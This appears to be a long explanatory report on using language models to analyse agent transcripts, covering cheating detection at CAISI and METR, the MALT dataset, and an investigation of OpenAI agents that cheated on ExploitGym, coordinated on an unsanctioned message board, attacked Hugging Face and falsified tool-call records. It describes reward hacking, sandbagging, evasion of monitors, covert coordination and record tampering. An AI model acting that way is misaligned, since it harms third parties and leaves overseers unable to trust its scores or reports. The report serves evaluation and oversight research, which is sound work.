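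A language model turns a benchmark task into a new test with its own environment and grading script. The test must pass some checks: a reference solution has to succeed, an agent that does nothing has to fail, and a separate agent reviews the test for shortcuts and missing requirements. If the agent under test fails, a model reads the transcript and identifies the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurred, the condition that triggered it, and the correction.

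The system then builds what Huang and colleagues call sibling tasks, which keep the trigger for the error but change its context. In their example, an agent analyses a spreadsheet file and stops without saving the report. In a sibling task, the agent queries a database instead but must still save the result. If there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, the system labels it agent behaviour. If it recurs in none, the system treats it as specific to the original task.

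This threshold is more lenient than it sounds, because a sibling counts if the error appears in any of the agent's three attempts at it. An error that occurs independently in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of appearing at least once in three attempts, and so about a 73% chance of appearing in at least two of three siblings. The label therefore covers errors that the agent can repeat in other settings, including many that it usually avoids.

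The team collected 1,244 explained failures across 347 generated environments and sorted them into 536 descriptions, an average of 2.3 failures per description. Several agents, for instance, planned a tool call but ended the run without making it. Others kept researching and never created the file they had to deliver. A table of results would show both failures as incomplete work, but a developer would fix them differently.

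These numbers don't measure how often the agent fails, because the team started from tasks it had already failed, built sibling tasks to provoke the same errors, and sometimes recorded several errors from one run. ProbeAgent is better suited to identifying the kinds of mistakes an agent makes than to measuring how often it makes them.

### What a summary leaves out

ProbeAgent groups failures using the summary and explanation of each one, without going back to the transcripts. It combines the two into a short text, converts the texts to embeddings, and links those that are close together. For doubtful pairs, a language model compares the explanations and decides whether they belong together. ProbeAgent also writes a description for each group, which must fit every member and exclude the most similar failures outside it. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures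 and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

The judge that tests a description also works from the explanations. If an explanation attributes a failure to a missing save when the real cause was a full disk, the failure will end up in the wrong group, and the description can still fit that group perfectly. The sibling tasks offer some protection, since an invented weakness should not recur, but they do not correct the explanations used for grouping.

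Transluce recommends summarising each transcript before clustering when there are too many to fit into one prompt. Summaries also make it easier to match two failures with the same cause, because they drop details such as file names and error codes. However, the clustering step can't recover anything the summariser left out. In Transluce's four-step example, a transcript of 100,000 tokens becomes one or two sentences, perhaps 50 tokens, about the agent's mistakes, and the model that forms the categories receives only those sentences. If the agent also deleted a user's files and the summariser did not classify that as a mistake, no category will include it.

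The invented run in which an agent copied expected_answer.txt shows how easily this happens. The summary "The agent inspected the folder and wrote the correct March total to answer.txt" is true, but it omits the `cp` command, so a researcher who later searched the summaries for cheating would miss the run.

Summaries also weaken citations. According to Transluce, a reading step can cite only what it received directly. A category built from summaries therefore cites those summaries, and a person checking it has to follow each one back to its transcript. For long transcripts, Docent also allows slices, such as the last five messages or the messages around an error. A slice leaves out the rest of the transcript but keeps the original wording and message numbers, so its citations still point to the transcript itself.

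In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the agent under test writes the summary itself. The benchmark puts agents in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. An agent proposes experiments, receives the resulting particle paths, and then submits a program that predicts the particles' motion and a short explanation of the law. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation against a human-written rubric, while software measures the program's error on new particles. To pass, an agent needs both a high explanation score and a low error. The strongest of the 11 models passed only about half the worlds.

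The program provides a check on the summary, which most transcript analysis lacks. An agent cannot pass with a fluent account of the wrong law, because its predictions will be inaccurate. The model with the smallest prediction error did not have the best explanations. But neither measure covers how the agent reached its answer, so a lucky guess can score as well as a careful series of experiments, and a judge that reads only the final explanation cannot detect whether the agent ignored evidence. Wiemann and colleagues cite a separate analysis of reasoning traces across eight scientific fields, which found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, sometimes while arriving at the right answer.

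## Finding cheating in test transcripts and what it does to capability scores

In December 2025 CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in the logs of its past evaluations. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### What CAISI counts as cheating

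Under CAISI's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have implemented it, so that solving the task no longer shows what they wanted to know. CAISI's *Background* explains that a model can cheat without breaking a written rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong.

CAISI distinguishes two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a later version of the software it has to fix. This can happen even on a benchmark newer than the model, because the agent finds the answer during the test rather than in its training data. In grader gaming, the agent passes the automatic checker without doing the task, for example by writing code that works only for the cases the checker tests.

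Earlier work had suggested that cheating could have a large effect on scores. Scale AI, which also tests models, found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked models' access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated on them in most cases.

### How the search worked

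CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it had three language models review each one. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewer received the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric. The rubric listed the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and an "other" category for anything new. A separate flag marked cases where cheating had led directly to a pass.

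For each suspected case, each reviewer gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported detections with an average score of at least 5. One very confident reviewer is not enough to meet this threshold, because scores of 10, 1 and 1 average only 4.

The team deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests starting, for example, by flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. People then read the flagged passages and tightened the rubric. They could easily discard a false alarm, but they were unlikely to look at a run that no reviewer had flagged.

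Disagreements between the reviewers helped the team find unclear rules in the rubric. The reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so the team gave them the score. On hacking puzzles, the reviewers mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts, because puzzle designers hide flags in many ways. They became much more reliable once they had write-ups of the intended solutions.

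CAISI staff checked every successful case in the published figures by hand. The reviewers may still have missed some, so CAISI presents its percentages as lower bounds.

### How many runs were affected

| Benchmark | Task | How agents cheated | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve puzzles from past hacking competitions | Looked up answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in software | Consulted a later version of the software | 0.1% |
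| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in software | Passed the tests without a proper fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Attack a server through a known flaw | Caused the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

On the first two benchmarks, very few models cheated successfully. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. OpenAI's o3 was responsible for both cases of consulting a later version, and OpenAI's o4-mini for all five improper fixes. Removing those five passes would lower o4-mini's score by one percentage point and leave the other models' scores unchanged. On Cybench, GPT-5 found an answer online three times and o3 once, and none of the other nine models succeeded this way.

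Several of CVE-Bench's 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found, so its higher rate reflects faults in the test as well as the models' tendency to cheat. The rate is a percentage of all runs, including failures, so cheating makes up a larger share of the passes. For example, if models had passed one run in five, cheating would account for about a quarter of those passes.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench, some agents edited the test files, which the scoring system restores before grading. Neither kind of attempt affected scores, but only because the grading methods prevented it.

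Developers have found similar weaknesses in the benchmarks they use to advertise their models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Poolside, states that all four of its agent benchmarks were open to cheating, through either solutions left in the software's version history or web search. Poolside removed the version history, used a model to judge its runs, then reviewed the results by hand and found no significant cheating.

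### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating is much more frequent among successful runs on long tasks. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) restates its finding that, on tasks that take people many hours, a sizeable minority of apparently successful runs involved cheating, such as hacking the evaluation. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, gives the share as 16%. METR describes its figure as a minimum. The figure covers only successful runs, so it is not directly comparable with CAISI's percentages, which cover all runs.

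In June 2026 METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result changed completely depending on how METR treated cheating. The test measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate this, METR runs the model on a set of software tasks (more than 100, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*) and fits a curve of success rate against human time.

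METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards those runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

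The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons had been doubling every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. By the lowest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, and behind Claude Mythos.

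Each way of counting the runs relies on a different assumption about what the model would have done without the loophole. Marking them as failures assumes it would have failed, so the estimate is too low if it could have solved any of the tasks properly. B4's refusals distorted its score in UK AISI's check in the same way. Marking the runs as successes credits the model with work it avoided.

Discarding the runs leaves too little evidence, even though it looks neutral. METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for estimating the time horizon. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so estimates of 71 or 270 hours also depend on extending the curve far beyond any task METR ran. Repeating the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would be more informative than any of the three calculations.

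METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

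METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether a falling cheating rate means less cheating unless they also know how well their detectors work.

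METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents new results, and Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks reduce the need to extend the curve, but they don't settle how to count runs in which the agent cheated.

### How well detectors find cheating

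To measure a detector's accuracy, evaluators need transcripts whose correct labels they already know. METR (2025) built such a collection, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), with 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR has published 7,179 of them and withheld those from private tasks.

People reviewed only 2,690 of the transcripts, despite the dataset's name. Of these, 1,014 are honest runs and 1,676 show some behaviour of interest. METR presumes the other 8,229 are honest, but an estimated 6% of them, nearly 500, are mislabelled. METR therefore used only the reviewed transcripts to test its detectors.

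The collection contains just 103 natural examples of reward hacking, in which a model tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints without being prompted to. METR found them by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having models classify transcripts. A person then confirmed each one. These methods favour cheating that is easy to notice. If an agent cheated subtly and got an ordinary score, its run is probably not among the 103, so detectors are not penalised for missing that kind of cheating.

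METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it created them. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways, which produced most of the collection's 1,505 prompted runs. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made detection too easy. METR had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite those passages to make underperforming look like the model's own idea. A spot check of 100 runs found no incorrect edits, but METR cautions that the prompted examples are often obvious and may be unrealistic.

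Each detector was a language model with a prompt. It read the transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated in each piece for context, and returned a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best one, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

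METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of honest runs during an evaluation. At that false-alarm rate, the best detectors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The 87% figure is based on only about a hundred examples, so chance alone could shift it by six or seven percentage points in either direction. When cheating is as rare as it was on Cybench, at three runs in a thousand, people would have to sort through about 50 false alarms per thousand runs to confirm two or three real cases.

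Detectors missed some obvious cheating. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the clock that the scoring script used. The detector, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, with a statement that the agent had not manipulated any timers. Detectors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so moving the threshold does little to balance misses against false alarms. CAISI found that averaging several reviewers' scores produced a more graded score.

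Hiding the chain of thought made little difference to how well reward hacking was detected, though METR had few examples with visible reasoning. Evidence of reward hacking is usually in the agent's code or commands. Sandbagging became noticeably harder to detect, probably because some of it shows only in the model's reasoning.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives more recent evidence that a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it cheated. The institute used a model-based monitor on its cybersecurity tests and found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. The models often did not discuss the cheating in their chains of thought. When asked afterwards, they did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

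More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests, but they generally did on the benchmarks of impossible tasks from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic. AISI's result suggests that training methods matter as well as ability. AISI staff also made a task impossible by accident when they misconfigured a test. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems and set off a security alert. It did no damage, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

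A detector can also miss cheating when the transcript is incomplete. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on 90 runs with those of another benchmark's auditors. The judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the transcript did not include the agent's script for preparing training data.

### Cheating or a legitimate solution

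Reviewers can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it cheated. In CVE-Bench, for example, an agent was meant to exploit a particular flaw to cause a certain effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. Some agents overloaded the server instead. CAISI's instructions had not required them to use the flaw, and a real attacker who wanted the server offline might be satisfied with that result. CAISI still counts these runs as cheating because it wanted to know whether the agents could exploit the flaw.

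The old instructions were also too strict in limiting agents to the information and files provided. CAISI thinks it reasonable for an agent to download the software's source code and inspect it, as human researchers often do. An agent that followed the rule faced a harder task than one that ignored it, so comparing their scores would partly have measured how willing each was to break the rule.

CAISI's new instructions allow agents to inspect the source code but not to look up analyses of the flaw, and they count causing the effect any other way as a failure. These clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the reviewer models. CAISI has taken its coding tests offline, and it limits internet access in its cybersecurity tests to software installation and approved websites. Where agents often break the rules, it suggests adding a judge that automatically marks those runs as failures. The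 judge's mistakes would then change the scores, so its accuracy would need checking as carefully as the grader's.

Better instructions make scores easier to compare, but they don't show how an agent behaves when a user leaves the rules unstated. CAISI treats whether an agent is willing to violate the spirit of an instruction as a separate question that matters for real-world use. Instructions can also change how a model behaves. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety says that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating.

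Cheating rates therefore vary with the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark. Its rate was 4.1% in an assessment by the security company Gray Swan, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Models from Google and from Elon Musk's AI company had rates above 50% on both tests, so the broad ranking seems more reliable than the exact figures.

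Evaluators can classify the same action differently. CAISI lists guessing a flag as an unsuccessful form of cheating. In its 2025 check, UK AISI used a scaffold that allowed unlimited guesses and treated B1's many guesses as poor work. METR partly avoids this problem in MALT by using separate labels for behaviours such as bypassing constraints, hard-coding answers and trying every possible solution, so researchers can decide which to count.

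*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, sets out more explicit rules. Its auditors count an attempt to cheat only if the agent carried out the action and the commands themselves show its purpose. They still count attempts that the agent later reversed or that the system blocked. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding, but the auditors never require it, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models. Agents may reuse public methods and code. The auditors record ambiguous cases and false claims of success separately.

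Language models read every OWE-Bench run, and people checked each case counted as cheating against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The auditors did not count eleven borderline cases, including one type in which an agent used an edited copy of a checker to take measurements during development. They published these cases with the run and step numbers, so anyone who prefers a stricter definition can add them to the total.

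## The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other, but about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack the website Hugging Face.

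The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat. ExploitGym's designers estimate that for 30% to 40% of its targets, the specified flaw cannot be used to break in. Agents given such targets looked for other ways to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the scorer they expected worked. OpenAI had not used one, so an agent that just submitted its flag would have passed.

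OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August. An agent's actions often made sense only alongside messages from other agents, so the investigators had to connect more than a thousand transcripts with one another, whereas in the cases described so far a reader could judge each transcript on its own.

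### Three visits to OpenAI

The original plan was a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and the records grew each time.

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts | Message board entries | Limit on tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
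| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

OpenAI had collected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search works well for finding dramatic moments, but the transcripts it finds can't show how many agents took part or what the others were doing.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address, 1,196 in all. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, produced 122 of them. The rest came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the highly persistent internal model, or HPIM. With the earlier transcripts, the collection came to about 1,300.

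Because this rule is explicit, readers can tell that the collection leaves out agents that never used the board. The 700 attackers are a majority of the agents that used the board, but a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

The board's records came from a copy of about 20 million entries in one of OpenAI's internal systems. About 1.2 million entries began with the two letters that agents consistently used to mark their messages. The investigators examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that those entries were not intentional communication.

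### The reading load

OpenAI redacted some of the figures on transcript length. At an assumed average of 5 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would hold 6.5 billion tokens. A person who reads 40 million tokens in a working year would need more than 160 years to read them.

At OpenAI's final limit of 400 million tokens a minute, models could read the same amount in about 16 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes at the first visit's limit. Each new question may require another pass. Twelve passes would take a little over three hours at the final limit but more than 32 hours at the original one, which is most of a two-day visit.

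OpenAI gave the investigators free API credits to pay for model calls, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. This is around $300 per transcript, and ten times the cost of all the runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, working as what the investigators call analysis agents. These agents searched the records, wrote summaries and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read. They often managed large groups of sub-agents, which read parts of the material and reported back.

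The analysis agents' summaries were themselves long, at well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, which is also an assumption, one person would need more than 33 hours to read a thousand pages once, without checking any of it against the transcripts. The investigators checked what they could, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the agents.

### Tracing messages to their authors

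A large collection of transcripts can still lack important ones. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages written on the board between 7 and 13 July, excluding pieces of files. An analysis agent searched every transcript for the point at which an agent wrote each message, and tried other approaches if its first search failed. A complete collection would include the writing of every message, so the share of messages that could not be traced gives an estimate of what is missing.

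The analysis agent found the exact tool call that wrote 93 of the messages. For six more it found the probable author but not the moment of writing. In some of these cases the transcript stopped too early, and in others a reset of the agent's workspace had wiped part of the log. One message had no identifiable author. (The published breakdown lists eight cases besides the 93, one too many, probably because one message fits two descriptions.)

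In a sample of 100 messages, 99 appear to come from agents in the collection, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that these agents account for well over 95% of activity on the board. The transcripts show only 93 of the messages being written, so they estimate that a bit over 90% of activity is on record, though a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. This is consistent with a separate calculation, which suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

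Agents that posted often are more likely to appear in the sample, and agents that only read messages can't appear at all. Tracing also misses communication outside the board. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the same internal system. The estimate is consistent with what the investigators saw, but they did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged some information outside that system, though apparently only a small part of the total.

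An earlier round of tracing had shown how incomplete the 285 transcripts were. Fifteen of the 100 messages sampled in that round were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent traced three of them to their authors. OpenAI traced six when it searched more thoroughly. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

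The two searches of the same 15 messages also give a rough idea of how well the analysis agent traced messages, since it missed at least half of the authors it could have found. Such misses make a collection look less complete than it is, so they do not cast doubt on the later figure of over 90%. A false match would make it look more complete, but a person can check an exact match by comparing the message with the tool call. The two coverage figures also measure slightly different things, since the 30% refers to messages about the attack and the 90% to everything on the board.

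The low figure seems to have persuaded OpenAI to offer the investigators more records. On 3 August they had given OpenAI a detailed proposal for a broader set, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing records because collecting the rest would take much longer. The draft of 7 August warned that the transcripts probably contained only a minority of the attack and that important events might be missing. Five days later OpenAI sent its own coverage estimate and invited the investigators back to study a more complete set.

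### How the conclusions changed

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They had received the full copy of the board only late on the last day. After the second visit, they could describe the main types of message and how agents dealt with ethical objections, but they did not know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was.

The investigators answered much of that question on their third visit. With nearly all the authors available, they could reconstruct projects that involved dozens or hundreds of agents. One agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator.

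Some earlier interpretations were wrong. The investigators first took "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, for a phase of a joint project, but the fuller set of transcripts showed that it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. Tracing messages to their authors showed that it usually did.

Messages were hard to understand without the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The board's first message asked for ideas about a flaw with "no consumer". The writing agent's reasoning explained that the program threw away the flaw's output, so nothing could use it to reveal the flag. Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that code words like this often confused the analysis agents. Cotra added that the team understood the complex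 way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI. The most complete records thus arrived when little time was left to check how the analysis agents had interpreted them.

The account of the agents' motives also changed. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. To examine this, the investigators had analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Each agent could have several motives, and the analysis agents labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding a solution or the records of other attempts.

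When the analysis agents had to choose a main motive for each attacker, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to inspect the labels carefully. Interest in the scorer was therefore probably widespread, but it is less certain that it outweighed the search for solutions. The labels also rely on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, which may not fully explain their actions.

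### Sorting the message board

The investigators sorted the 1.2 million entries using text patterns, most of which analysis agents had written. For example, an entry counted as a question or request if it began with a word such as "ask" or "help".

| Type of entry | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Pieces of files | 1,048,169 |
| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
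| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination | 3,854 |
| Automatic logs | 3,146 |
| Not classified | 81,751 |

Pieces of files make up 87% of the entries because agents had to split each file into many parts. Counting raw entries therefore makes it look as if the agents did little except send files. The pieces belong to only 5,855 files, or about 180 pieces per file. If each file counts once, the 1.2 million entries shrink to over 70,000 messages and files. The exact number depends on the counting rules. Wijk and colleagues give about 63,000 messages other than files in one place, while their table adds up to nearly 71,000.

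The patterns were deliberately too broad, so software checked the file count by putting the candidate pieces in order and trying to decode them. This produced 4,489 valid files, and text that merely resembled part of a file would rarely pass this test. Another 1,366 showed clear signs of being incomplete or damaged files. The investigators opened or ran only a small share of the files, so they know much more about how many files the agents exchanged than about what the files contained.

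The patterns for other messages had no comparable test. The investigators read samples from each category but did not inspect every rule. One set of patterns, meant to find automatic reports that agents had set up to learn how the scorer behaved, flagged 351 entries. The investigators expect most of them to be false positives.

Text patterns can identify a question but not the project it belongs to. To find the project, GPT-5.6 Sol first read the transcripts one context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) at a time. In each window, it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and summarised them in light of what the agent was doing. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned the messages to projects.

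This second dataset contains about 110,000 messages, probably more than the agents sent, because some appear twice and others failed to post. Terra also could not reliably distinguish attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts. The broad shifts over time, such as the move towards Hugging Face on 11 July, are more reliable than the exact share of any project.

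### Twelve searches through every transcript

During the first visit, an analysis agent looked for important behaviours in random samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. With higher token limits, the investigators could search all the transcripts. They eventually ran twelve classifier sweeps. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol checked every context window in the collection for one kind of behaviour.

For each sweep, Sol listed the passages that best showed the behaviour. It explained what was happening in each one, gave it a subcategory where possible and rated its importance from 1 to 5, with a reason. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, looked further into some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The random selection matters because the highest-rated passages alone would misrepresent what was typical.

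The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps. It included both agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems and agents whose work was clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching for passwords or keys left exposed online. A narrower definition would have given a lower number. Another sweep found many agents that helped others without any clear benefit to their own task.

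Sol's search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten passages. Some were false positives, and the investigators counted between three and six real cases. None of these agents warned anyone. The investigators had no set of human-labelled transcripts, like METR's MALT, to measure how many real cases Sol had missed.

The sweeps are therefore weaker evidence that a behaviour was absent or rare than that it occurred. The investigators could check whether an agent had done what Sol described by reading the quoted passage, but they had no such check for the conclusion that agents only rarely thought about deceiving humans. That conclusion has some outside support, since OpenAI's researchers had the same impression and the company's own scans, then unfinished, had found nothing notable. But the investigators warn that they could have missed a few much clearer cases.

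Definitions affected the results here too. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Sol seems to have interpreted that criterion narrowly, and earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

The investigators ran more sweeps than they had time to study. They read little of the analysis on large joint projects and team structures. They relied mainly on examples from the earlier set of 285 transcripts to study attempts to evade automatic security checks. Models could search 1,300 transcripts for another behaviour within minutes, but each search produced more documents for the three investigators to read.

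### Working out when things happened

To reconstruct the attack, the investigators needed to know the order of events across many agents. The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it could not recover those timestamps within the available time and computing budget.

Agents sometimes learned the time by accident, for example by running the command that prints the date. The investigators had an analysis agent write a program that collected these times, checked that each came from a tool's output, and estimated the times of the messages in between. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, ten messages later, 14:05, the program would date the fourth of those messages to 14:02. It assumed that every message took equally long, so its estimates could be inaccurate when one command ran for an hour.

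The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, though the worst was off by about nine hours.

This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur in clusters, so a hidden time usually had another known time close by, while many ordinary actions did not. The test is also a poor measure of accuracy at the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where the program often had to extrapolate. As a second check, the investigators asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten times that agents had learned from their tools were right to within seconds, and the ten estimated times were right to within a few minutes.

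Timing errors of a few minutes hardly matter for a chart of hourly activity, but they matter more for claims about which agent discovered something first. One sweep dated a case of tampering to a time before the board existed. The investigators think this is probably a mistake in the transcript order, the estimated time or the classification.

### Mistakes by the analysis agents

The analysis agents made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims failed a check.

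Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). He half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". Better prompts reduced some of the problems, but Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

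The analysis agents repeatedly made the mistake of accepting the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project on Hugging Face, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because "the board" had approved the change.

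The attackers used the message board to coordinate. Semafor compared the AI analysis to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job. In The Indian Express, Wijk called the analysis "very credulous". The example also shows that a second opinion from the same model gives limited protection, since the model can make the same mistake both times.

This bias affects counts as well as single anecdotes. Wijk and colleagues worry that their examples make the agents look less deceptive than they were, or more impressive and better organised. Reading more transcripts would not correct this, because errors that always favour the agents under investigation don't cancel out in a large count, as random errors in a few labels largely would.

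Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, the analyst, had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They also point out that reading so many transcripts about agents working together could have made Sol more inclined to protect the agents it was studying.

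A less capable model would have been less likely to deceive the investigators, but it might also have understood less. Greenblatt noted that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents under investigation. The investigators could test Sol's conclusions by having another developer's model reread a random sample of transcripts without seeing those conclusions. Disagreements would show where the results depend on which model reads the transcripts, though agreement could still reflect errors that both models share.

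Even a careful and honest analysis agent answers only the questions it receives. Sloan, in *digital pantograph*, argues that people who read documents themselves also come up with new questions, which an investigation often needs. The search for tampering supports his point. An early sweep for deception missed that the agents had succeeded in altering their records. The investigators came across examples during follow-up work and only then added a sweep to look for more.

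### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of tool calls. All the cases the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests, and the investigators saw no sign that agents had falsified records to hide a larger action.

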